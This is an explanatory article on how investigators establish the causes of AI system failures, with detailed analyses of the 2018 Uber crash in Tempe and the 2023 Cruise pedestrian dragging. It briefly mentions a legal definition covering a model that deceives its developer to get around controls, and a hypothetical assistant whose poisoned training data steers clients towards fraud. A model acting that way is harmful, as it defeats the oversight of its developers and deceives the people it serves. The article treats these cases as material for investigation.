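# What public investigations of AI system failures have established about cause

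## What does it mean to establish the cause of an AI failure?

A public investigation of an AI failure is an inquiry into why a deployed AI system did harm or misbehaved, with findings that anyone can read. Accident boards, regulators, courts, journalists and the companies themselves have carried out such inquiries into driverless cars, trading programs, chatbots, software agents that act on a user's behalf, risk-scoring models and recommender systems. Most of these systems contain a component that learned its behaviour from data. Some, especially trading programs, followed rules that a programmer wrote, and an investigator can look for the fault by reading those rules.

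An incident is an event in which an AI system in use caused harm, nearly did, or plainly departed from what its maker intended. Official definitions are often narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, and the European Union's AI Act does much the same for a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also covers one kind of event that need not cause harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Whether near misses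 are included affects what anyone can learn about cause, because an investigator who sees only harmful incidents cannot compare them with cases in which the same fault did no damage.

### Four levels of explanation

Suppose a delivery robot hits a half-open garden gate. We can explain the collision at four levels.

- Sequence, or what happened and in what order: the robot left the pavement at 14:02, kept to walking pace and struck the gate nine seconds later without braking.
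- Mechanism, or which component, setting or input produced the behaviour: the program that finds obstacles in the camera image gave the gate's thin bars a score just below the threshold for braking.
- Origin, or why that component was as it was: the engineers had trained the program on street photographs, and almost none of them contained an open gate with thin bars.
- Organisational cause, or the decisions, incentives and checks that let the fault reach the public: managers had cut the trial on private paths from six weeks to one to meet a launch date, and nobody had the job of collecting reports of near misses.

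Each level needs its own evidence. Video and position logs establish the sequence. Establishing the mechanism requires the detector's stored scores or a test that reproduces them. Establishing the origin requires the training photographs, and even then the shortage of gates is only a suspected cause until someone retrains the detector with more gates and the misses stop. Emails, minutes and interviews are evidence of the managers' role. They could prove that the managers shortened the trial without showing whether a longer one would have exposed the fault.

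Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group causes differently, into system factors (such as training data and standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information that reached the agent) and "cognitive errors", meaning observable flaws in how an agent took in information, chose an action or carried it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind. None of the three categories is specifically about management, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that investigations should also examine institutional choices. It uses aviation as a model, because investigators there almost always examine the maintenance schedules, training and communication failures behind a technical fault.

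### The but-for test and the root cause

The but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened if one factor had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. It is the most widely used legal test of whether something contributed to an outcome, according to *Causation in the law*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and critics have faulted it for counting both too much and too little as a cause.

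The but-for test counts too many things as causes because every event has many necessary conditions. The robot would not have hit the gate but for the low score, the missing photographs, the householder who left the gate ajar and the customer who ordered lunch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example: a president's death required his grandmother to have given birth to his mother, but nobody would call that birth the cause of his death. The test also misses causes when two faults would each have been enough. If the robot's brakes had also failed that afternoon, fixing only the detector or only the brakes would not have prevented the collision, so the test counts neither fault as a cause. Software adds another difficulty because a robot with no detector is not a useful comparison. The investigator has to ask what would have happened with a different detector, and the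 answer depends on which one.

The list therefore has to be narrowed. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that the everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions" often narrows it on factual grounds, a claim that *Causation Outside the Law* discusses. Others have concluded that the selection always rests on policy.

Accident inquiries give the second view a good deal of support. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2004 that an analyst can always add an earlier event to the chain, so that the "root cause" depends on where the analyst stops (Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*). An inquiry in search of someone to blame often stops on reaching a suitable person. Her example is the loss of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to use an approach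 named Rozo and then typed R into the flight computer, where R stood for a different radio beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes those events, yet Leveson lists seven explanations of the step from the request to the keystroke:

- the captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot;
- the pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path;
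- the chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo;
- the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate identifiers;
- the supplier of the charts had not told airlines about the mismatch;
- no international standard governed such databases.

All seven are plausible, and each points to a different remedy and often a different culprit. An inquiry can choose only among factors that the evidence supports, so if it blames the weather, it has to show that the weather made a difference.

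The term "root cause analysis" does not specify where an investigation should stop. *The problem with root cause analysis* explains that the term covers a range of approaches and tools, not a single technique. In health care, where the practice is common, analysts have often stopped at a human error without asking what led to it, according to Wong and Pawlicki (2025) in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*.

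Official bodies use more guarded terms. Under its rules, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) determines "one or more probable causes" of an accident, but does not investigate to determine rights, liability or blame. A probable cause is a formal finding on why an accident happened. A contributing factor is something that made the event more likely or worse but is not named as its main cause. Staff draft the report, and the Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause (NTSB, *Post Accident Guidance*, 2024). The line between a probable cause and a contributing factor therefore depends partly on the members' judgement of what deserves emphasis.

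### Chains of events and systems

Any choice of cause depends on some picture of how accidents happen. The older picture is a chain. In the 1930s Heinrich drew accidents as a row of falling dominoes, most of them concerning the worker. In 1990 Reason proposed the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation's safeguards are slices with holes that open, close and shift, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. He distinguished active failures, such as an operator's slip, from latent conditions deeper in the organisation, such as poor training or understaffing. Wong and Pawlicki still class his model as a chain because the path through the slices is a line, although the model gives the organisation far more weight than Heinrich's dominoes did.

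Leveson grants that the chain works well when physical parts fail and in relatively simple systems. It also gives an investigator definite links, each of which can be checked with the but-for test.

Leveson objects that some accidents involve no broken link. She writes that when the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were lost, every component met its specification, and the losses resulted from how the components affected one another. An obstacle detector that misses one object in a thousand may likewise be performing as its makers promised. Her alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of the process and feedback on its state. The robot's managers had the goal and the power to ground the fleet, but their picture of the detector was wrong because they had never arranged to collect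 reports of near misses. It is hard to represent this kind of feedback loop as a chain of events.

The systems account also allows for slow decline. Before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, years of cost-cutting had removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. Leveson argues that if a worker had not left out a safety disk that day, something else would have set off an accident. A similar but less catastrophic leak the year before supports her argument. But it is itself a but-for claim, and nobody can run the plant again to test it.

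Wong and Pawlicki review comparisons in health care, which found that a technique based on STAMP identified more causal factors than root cause analysis, but that practitioners had trouble understanding and drawing its diagrams. A longer list of factors is not necessarily more accurate, and "inadequate feedback" is harder to test than a brake's failure to engage. A chain-of-events account is more useful for establishing sequence and mechanism, while a systems account is more useful for establishing organisational causes.

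### General and specific causation

Some harms leave no chain of physical events to reconstruct. Courts met this problem in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, and they divide the question of cause in two. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for US judges, defines general causation as whether an agent can cause a disease, and specific causation as whether it did so in a particular individual.

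Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology* (2021), illustrate the gap with a case loosely based on real litigation. Ms Jones took Lipitor, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and developed diabetes. Studies of groups can help show whether Lipitor causes diabetes at all. But she also had several risk factors for the disease: her age, a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent. She had to prove that the drug more likely than not caused her own diabetes, and the published science on that question was mostly the same group data.

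Suppose that 30 in 1,000 people who take a drug fall ill, compared with 20 in 1,000 similar people who do not take it. If the drug protects nobody, a careful study could establish that it causes about ten of the 30 cases, but not which ten.

Sanders and colleagues place accident investigation in a grey zone between science and its application, because it looks directly for the cause of one event. A crash leaves skid marks and data, but when someone comes to harm after months of using a chatbot or video feed, the case is more like that of Ms Jones, with many possible causes acting together.

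### What a learned component changes

In a robot that follows written rules, an engineer can find the line that makes it brake for anything nearer than a metre and ask who wrote it. A detector trained to recognise gates relies instead on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusted gradually until the outputs fitted the examples. No single line contains a rule for recognising gates, so an investigator may know exactly which score the detector produced and still not know why.

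Specialists can estimate which training examples influenced a model's output, compare the model's weights with those of an earlier version, or examine its internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats the results as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause, because in large models these methods are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and difficult for outsiders to reproduce.

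A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers from one run to the next. A system's behaviour may also depend on the software version, the settings, the documents it retrieved and the state of its tools. If the provider updates or retires the model before the inquiry starts, nobody can examine the system that did the harm.

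Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which holds the weights and training data, attributes the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and retrieved documents but no access to the model, and concludes with medium confidence how the fault played out in its own deployment. A regulator that sees only outputs can demonstrate a pattern of harm, but cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. The example shows how an investigator's access limits what they can conclude, though the provider's "high confidence" is hard to reconcile with the warning about the methods behind it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the provider usually holds the best evidence of a fault's origin, and that whoever first suffers the harm cannot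 get it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about cause comes in roughly five strengths.

Records such as logs, video and conversation transcripts are the weakest evidence of cause. They can establish the order of events and, if the system stored its intermediate outputs, narrow down the mechanism. They cannot show what would have happened otherwise, which the but-for test asks about. All stronger evidence still depends on records, because investigators cannot replay inputs that were not saved.

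In an unchanged replay, investigators run the system again on the recorded inputs. If a robot's software again fails to apply the brakes, for example, the software and those inputs are enough to produce the failure, and investigators don't need a mechanical brake fault to explain it. The replay does not show which part of the software or inputs was responsible. If the failure does not recur, the result is harder to interpret, because the software version may differ, some context may be missing, or the original failure may have happened by chance. When a system's output varies between runs, one replay means little, and investigators need to measure the failure rate over many.

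Investigators can apply the but-for test by replaying a recording of the failure with one thing changed. For example, they can thicken the gate's bars in the recorded images and see whether the robot brakes. The result is less reliable if the edit also changes other things in the images, and a recording cannot show how people nearby would have reacted if the robot had behaved differently. To test in the same way whether the failure originated in the training data, investigators would have to change the data and retrain the model, which is very expensive for a large model.

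Reversal means undoing a suspected change in the live system to see whether the failure stops. The same logic applies to Ms Jones's cholesterol, which rose whenever she stopped taking Lipitor and fell when she resumed. Her diabetes offered no such comparison. Reversal tests a change with real users under real conditions, but companies often undo several changes together, and a success then shows only that at least one of them mattered. A careful altered replay can be better evidence than a reversal of that kind.

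The best controlled experiments randomly assign people or system runs to have the suspected factor or not. Chance then spreads other differences evenly between the groups, which makes these experiments the strongest evidence of general causation. They measure an average effect, which does not settle what caused a single case. Ethics also limits which experiments can be run on people. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that toxicologists can control a dose but work on animals and cells, while epidemiologists study people but can seldom control their exposure. Similarly, a laboratory test of a chatbot with simulated users can control the conditions but does not observe real people.

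### Who investigates

Who conducts an inquiry largely determines which of these kinds of evidence it can obtain. Journalists choose their own questions but can compel almost no disclosure. Freedom-of-information laws help them get records from public bodies, but otherwise they rely on leaks, interviews and their own tests.

A company investigating its own product has the fullest access and doesn't need to compel anyone outside to cooperate. It also decides what to publish in its postmortem, its own account of the failure. An outside firm it hires answers the question set in the contract, with the access the company grants.

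Courts decide whether a claimant has proved a legal claim. In US civil cases each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, but many cases settle before anyone rules on cause. An inquest in England and Wales is held to establish who died, and how, when and where. The coroner can require testimony and documents but may not decide civil or criminal liability.

Financial regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission look for breaches of market rules and can subpoena trading records and testimony. A defect regulator such as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asks whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It can demand a manufacturer's data and order a recall without fully explaining any single crash.

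Accident boards have the task closest to a pure search for cause. NTSB investigators can subpoena evidence and testimony, take possession of wreckage and records, and decide how they are tested. The Board may also admit the companies involved as parties to the inquiry, which brings in engineers who know the system but whose employer has an interest in the outcome. Its rules bar party representatives who hold legal positions or represent insurers, and a party that withholds information can lose its place. The Board had these powers, and unusually detailed data, when it investigated the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by a test car with an automated driving system in Tempe, Arizona.

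## What could investigators show when a driverless car kept detailed records?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV travelling at 39 mph struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, one that does all the driving within set conditions. The system was still in development, so an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away.

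The driving system logged what its sensors detected, how it labelled each object, where it predicted the object would go and what it planned to do. Cameras filmed the road and the operator, and Volvo's own modules separately recorded the car's motion. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines these records into a timeline with steps as short as a tenth of a second.

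### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its kind. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The NTSB used the log to reconstruct the woman's approach.

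| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
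| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator; plan to slow gradually |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past movement. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assigned her the goal of a car or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, not across it.

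Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it assigned them no goal. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it continued to label them as pedestrians, and it never labelled her as one.

The evidence for this part of the mechanism is strong. The log contains the labels, Uber described the rules that acted on them, and the labels and rules together explain the wrong predictions. The NTSB also found that the car's recorded motion was consistent with the data from Volvo's modules. It could not check the labels this way because only Uber's system had recorded them.

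### Why the car did not brake hard

With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted for the first time that the woman would be in the car's path. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, and allowed braking to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second (5 m/s³). It classed any situation beyond those limits as an emergency, in which the system began "action suppression". For one second, the system held back braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators that it had feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist.

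After that one second, a separate rule applied. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Either rule alone was enough to prevent useful hard braking. Without the one-second pause, the rule against braking hard just to soften a collision would still have applied at 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car would have sounded its alert and begun to slow gently at that point. If Uber had dropped that rule but kept the pause, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake hard. Under a but-for test, each rule taken alone would therefore seem to have made little difference, although together they ruled out any useful braking.

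Without either rule, the result would have depended on how quickly the brakes took effect. The estimates that follow use the NTSB's figures but are not its own. About 22 metres and 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second. If the brakes had immediately slowed it at 7 m/s², the impact speed *v* would be given by *v*² = 19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22, so the car would have hit at 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

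Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ did not allow braking to start so abruptly. Under that limit, the car's speed after *t* seconds would have been 19.2 − 2.5*t*² m/s, and its distance travelled 19.2*t* − 0.83*t*³ m. The car would have reached the woman after about 1.22 seconds, before the braking had built up to 7 m/s², and hit her at about 35 mph, only 4 mph slower than in the real crash.

After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which on the same assumptions gives an impact at about 23 mph. The brakes could also slow the car harder than the software permitted. The Tempe police calculated that the car could average 92 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity on that road, and braking that hard, applied instantly, would have stopped it a metre or two short of the woman. With emergency braking, the outcome could therefore have been anything from a 35 mph impact to no impact, depending on which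 of Uber's design choices one changes. All these estimates assume she was in the same place, although a slower car would have given her slightly more time to move on.

### Reruns with different software

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

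Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. In each version, she walked in a straight line at a constant pace. The simulated warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

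Volvo was assessing its own product, and those results assume that the sensors worked perfectly. They therefore don't test whether a car's sensors and software would recognise this woman at night, which was a large part of what needed testing. The results are also hard to reconcile with the limits that the NTSB lists for Volvo's system, which worked for pedestrians up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The car was doing almost 44 mph at that point, so a full 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 16 mph, not below 10.

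A physical test gives the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo of the same model and year at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB was more cautious than Volvo's numbers might support, concluding that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Leaving that system on would also have taken extra work. When Uber later did so, it first had to change its radars' frequency and agree with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority.

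Uber also ran data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. Uber reported that the newer version correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. According to the NTSB's final report, that would have prevented the crash.

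The rerun used software that Uber had changed in many ways. Uber had added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, kept an object's history when its label changed, removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. It had also made other changes that the NTSB does not list. The successful run shows that the changes together were enough, but not which ones were needed. If the car began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, the new emergency rules may never have been triggered.

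The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the public docket for the case, describes the rerun as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, whereas the final report says Uber simulated the circumstances, using the woman's known positions. If Uber used the recorded sensor data, the result is more informative, because it means the sensors had captured enough to identify her and the failure was in the processing. A reconstructed scene could have given the software cleaner data than the sensors recorded in the crash.

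Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. The rerun also could not show how the new software would behave in ordinary traffic. That matters because a fix can fail on the road, as it did later when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a fix.

### The operator and the probable cause

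The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the records showed no interaction with the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, and they showed that her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Video from inside the car shows that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She did so again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

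The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car was on a bend when its sensors first detected the woman, and the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her then. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres away. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could still have stopped in time. Allowing for the bend, the NTSB estimated that an operator had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and react.

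Visibility was important to this conclusion, and the dashboard video was misleading about it. The woman appears in the video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that the woman was visible but not how soon a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her.

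The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the car's automation because she was looking at her phone during the whole trip. It also named five contributing factors.

- Uber's safety risk assessment was inadequate. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, yet its software had no such provision. The division had no formal safety plan and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing.
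- Uber's oversight of operators was ineffective. Supervisors seldom watched the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's. Over eleven months Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.
- Uber lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
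- The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, though the Board's findings say only that her crossing was "possibly" due to the drug's effects.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently. The state did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan when a person was in the car.

The Board traced all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Its evidence for these failings is of a different kind from its evidence about the operator. Documents and interviews prove that the failings existed, but no test shows what would have happened without them. For example, a second crew member might have spotted the pedestrian or discouraged the operator from using the phone, but that crew member's job had been to record events on a laptop, which also required looking away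 from the road.

The order of the findings is open to dispute, and much of the case against putting the operator first comes from the Board's own statements. It called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had nonetheless made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. On that view, a lapse could have been predicted from any of the 254 operators at Uber's Tempe centre, and the decision to rely on a single operator explains more of the danger than the operator's conduct does.

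The argument for putting the operator first among the causes is that she did more than let her attention wander. Uber forbade phone use, and she had started the show a few minutes before the car entered a public road, so the tedium of that night's drive cannot have prompted her, though her 73 earlier automated runs of the route may have. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, made that connection in a statement supporting the decision. He blamed her phone use, but he also saw automation complacency in Uber's managers, who had removed the second crew member because testing was going well.

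The but-for test cannot rank the two causes, since either an attentive operator or a better driving system could have prevented the death. The order the Board chose also had little effect on its six recommendations, which all went to organisations: the federal safety regulator, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle administrators, and Uber.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi, which had nobody on board, hit her and stopped. It then moved forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

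Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit and accused it of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, while the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical root cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, combined the reports' scattered timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew conclusions that neither firm had drawn.

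The taxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. According to Exponent, the software checked whether she or the Nissan might cross the taxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. It then tracked her only intermittently. She landed 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the taxi, in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph and sped up slightly before it sent a command to brake, 0.25 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

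Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided the impact, based on a comparison of stopping distances and not on rerunning the software. It did not calculate how much a slightly later command would have reduced the harm. Braking at 0.78 seconds would have required the car to respond the instant the pedestrian landed, and Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, accepts that reasonable readers may think some delay unavoidable.

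The taxi had an earlier warning, however, when the Nissan hit the woman. Exponent concluded that the taxi's impact with her "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings, which put the first collision 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented the second. That is a long time for a computer. The published text does not explain the discrepancy, though the blacked-out pages may.

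Exponent also compared the taxi with a reasonable human driver, who would typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. By Exponent's figures, only a driver who reacted in about 2 seconds would have braked in time. The comparison may matter for judging Cruise's conduct, but it does not show what the machine could have done. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, sometimes accepting the software's confidence that it could safely accelerate towards a pedestrian and sometimes excusing the software because a human could not have reacted fast enough.

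### Why the taxi moved again

The cause of the dragging is clearer. Exponent found that the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side collision because it had estimated the woman's position incorrectly. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal impact of this kind, but it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It started moving about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest and reached 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel slip, which the system treated as a fault in the car's motion, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

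Exponent called the taxi's misreading of the impact as a side collision the root cause, and the map error a contributing factor. The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop and the taxi moved again. With a correct map, it would apparently have stayed where it was despite misreading the impact. Both errors were therefore necessary for the taxi to move, and Exponent's distinction between them is a matter of emphasis.

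Koopman puts more weight on a third factor, the rule that let the car move after a collision without waiting for a person. Remote staff connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving. Correcting the map or the car's reading of the collision would have prevented this dragging, but would still have let the car drive off on its own after another misjudged collision. He suggests that Cruise may have adopted the rule because the city had complained about Cruise taxis blocking traffic. This is plausible, but the published text offers no evidence for it.

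Koopman reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. As in the accidents Leveson describes, the parts worked as specified, but the design did not cope with the situation. Cruise still recalled the software a month after the crash. In its filing with NHTSA, the federal regulator, it listed 950 units and estimated that all had the defect. A system can therefore have a defect that calls for a recall without having a failure in an engineer's sense.

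### "But for the human driver"

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred "but for the human driver of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian". Koopman replies that this is "narrowly true" but far from complete. Road users will always do things that a driverless car did not cause, and a safe car has to respond reasonably to most of them. In his example, the pedestrian sees the Nissan in time and runs back across the taxi's lane, so the taxi faces a similar emergency without an earlier collision.

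His example shows that the same weakness could have caused harm without the Nissan, but it does not refute Quinn Emanuel's statement, which concerns what happened that night. It is equally true that the accident would not have happened if the woman had waited for the signal, and Exponent's calculation implies that the taxi would not have hit her if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact.

Koopman also points out that the taxi had earlier accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be clear by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower taxi would have been further away when the Nissan threw her into its lane. Koopman says only that a slower taxi "might have" avoided her. Nobody has published a simulation of the crash with only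 the taxi's speed changed, so the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Koopman points out that the Nissan's driver did not start the dragging. The Nissan remains a but-for cause, since without it the woman would not have been under the taxi, but Cruise's software moved the taxi again after it had stopped. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on.

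How much harm each event did is less clear. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path, and Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made the woman's injuries much worse. The Department of Motor Vehicles wrote only that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused further injury.

### What the commissioned reports left out

Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and files. It collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its task was to establish what Cruise had told regulators, and it expressly left the safety of the cars to others. It attributed the failure to disclose to poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not investigate why managers had approved a car that could move by itself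 after hitting someone.

Koopman reports that Exponent's remit also excluded safety engineering. He lists risk analysis, testing strategy and the backlog of known hazards among the subjects the reports do not discuss. As a result, neither inquiry covered the organisational causes of the crash. In Tempe, the NTSB chose its own scope and devoted much of its analysis to how Uber managed risk.

Quinn Emanuel did not interview regulators. Some contractors declined to speak or did not respond, several of them after Cruise had cut its workforce. One of these contractors was a remote assistant whose account appears in Cruise's earlier notes. Quinn Emanuel also could not establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles.

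Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report to protect confidential business information. The published text gives detailed speeds, distances and times, but long stretches of the sections on the moments around and after the impact are blank. Readers can check much of the sequence of events but have to take most of the explanation of the software on trust. Stanford CIS (2024), a comment from the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes the heavy redaction and describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants".

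Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light, but he considers the basic facts accurate. The facts that hurt Cruise, such as the missed chance to brake, are especially credible because the company had no reason to invent them. Statements that help Cruise and rest on analysis outsiders cannot see are more doubtful.

### The missing explanation of the learned components

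The Tempe investigation established that the system's labels for the woman kept changing and that this prevented it from predicting her path correctly, but not why the labels changed. At one point the NTSB attributed the failure to label her a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. But by the NTSB's own description, crosswalks affected the path the system predicted for a pedestrian after it had assigned that label, so they do not explain why it labeled a woman with a bicycle a vehicle. Elsewhere the NTSB wrote that identifying objects is difficult for any such system, which is true but does not explain this error.

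The public docket does not supply the missing details. The NTSB group that examined the driving system consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The group's report describes the sensors, the possible labels and the rules for predicting paths, but it gives no scores for the competing labels and does not describe the examples the software had learned from.

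Those examples may have included few people pushing bicycles across a dark road, but testing this would require the training data and a retrained version of the software. Investigators could also compare the March software with the September version, which labelled her correctly. Uber disclosed how its rules had changed between the two, but neither NTSB document explains what changed in the part that assigned the labels.

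Even less is public about Cruise. Koopman notes that machine learning produced the prediction that the woman would clear the taxi's lane. Exponent found that a side camera had her legs in view throughout the dragging, and that the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. Koopman infers that the system had "apparently" not learned from images of legs protruding from under a car. The inference is reasonable, but he drew it from the failure, without access to the training data. The software might have been trained on such images and still failed, or another part of the system might have discarded a correct detection.

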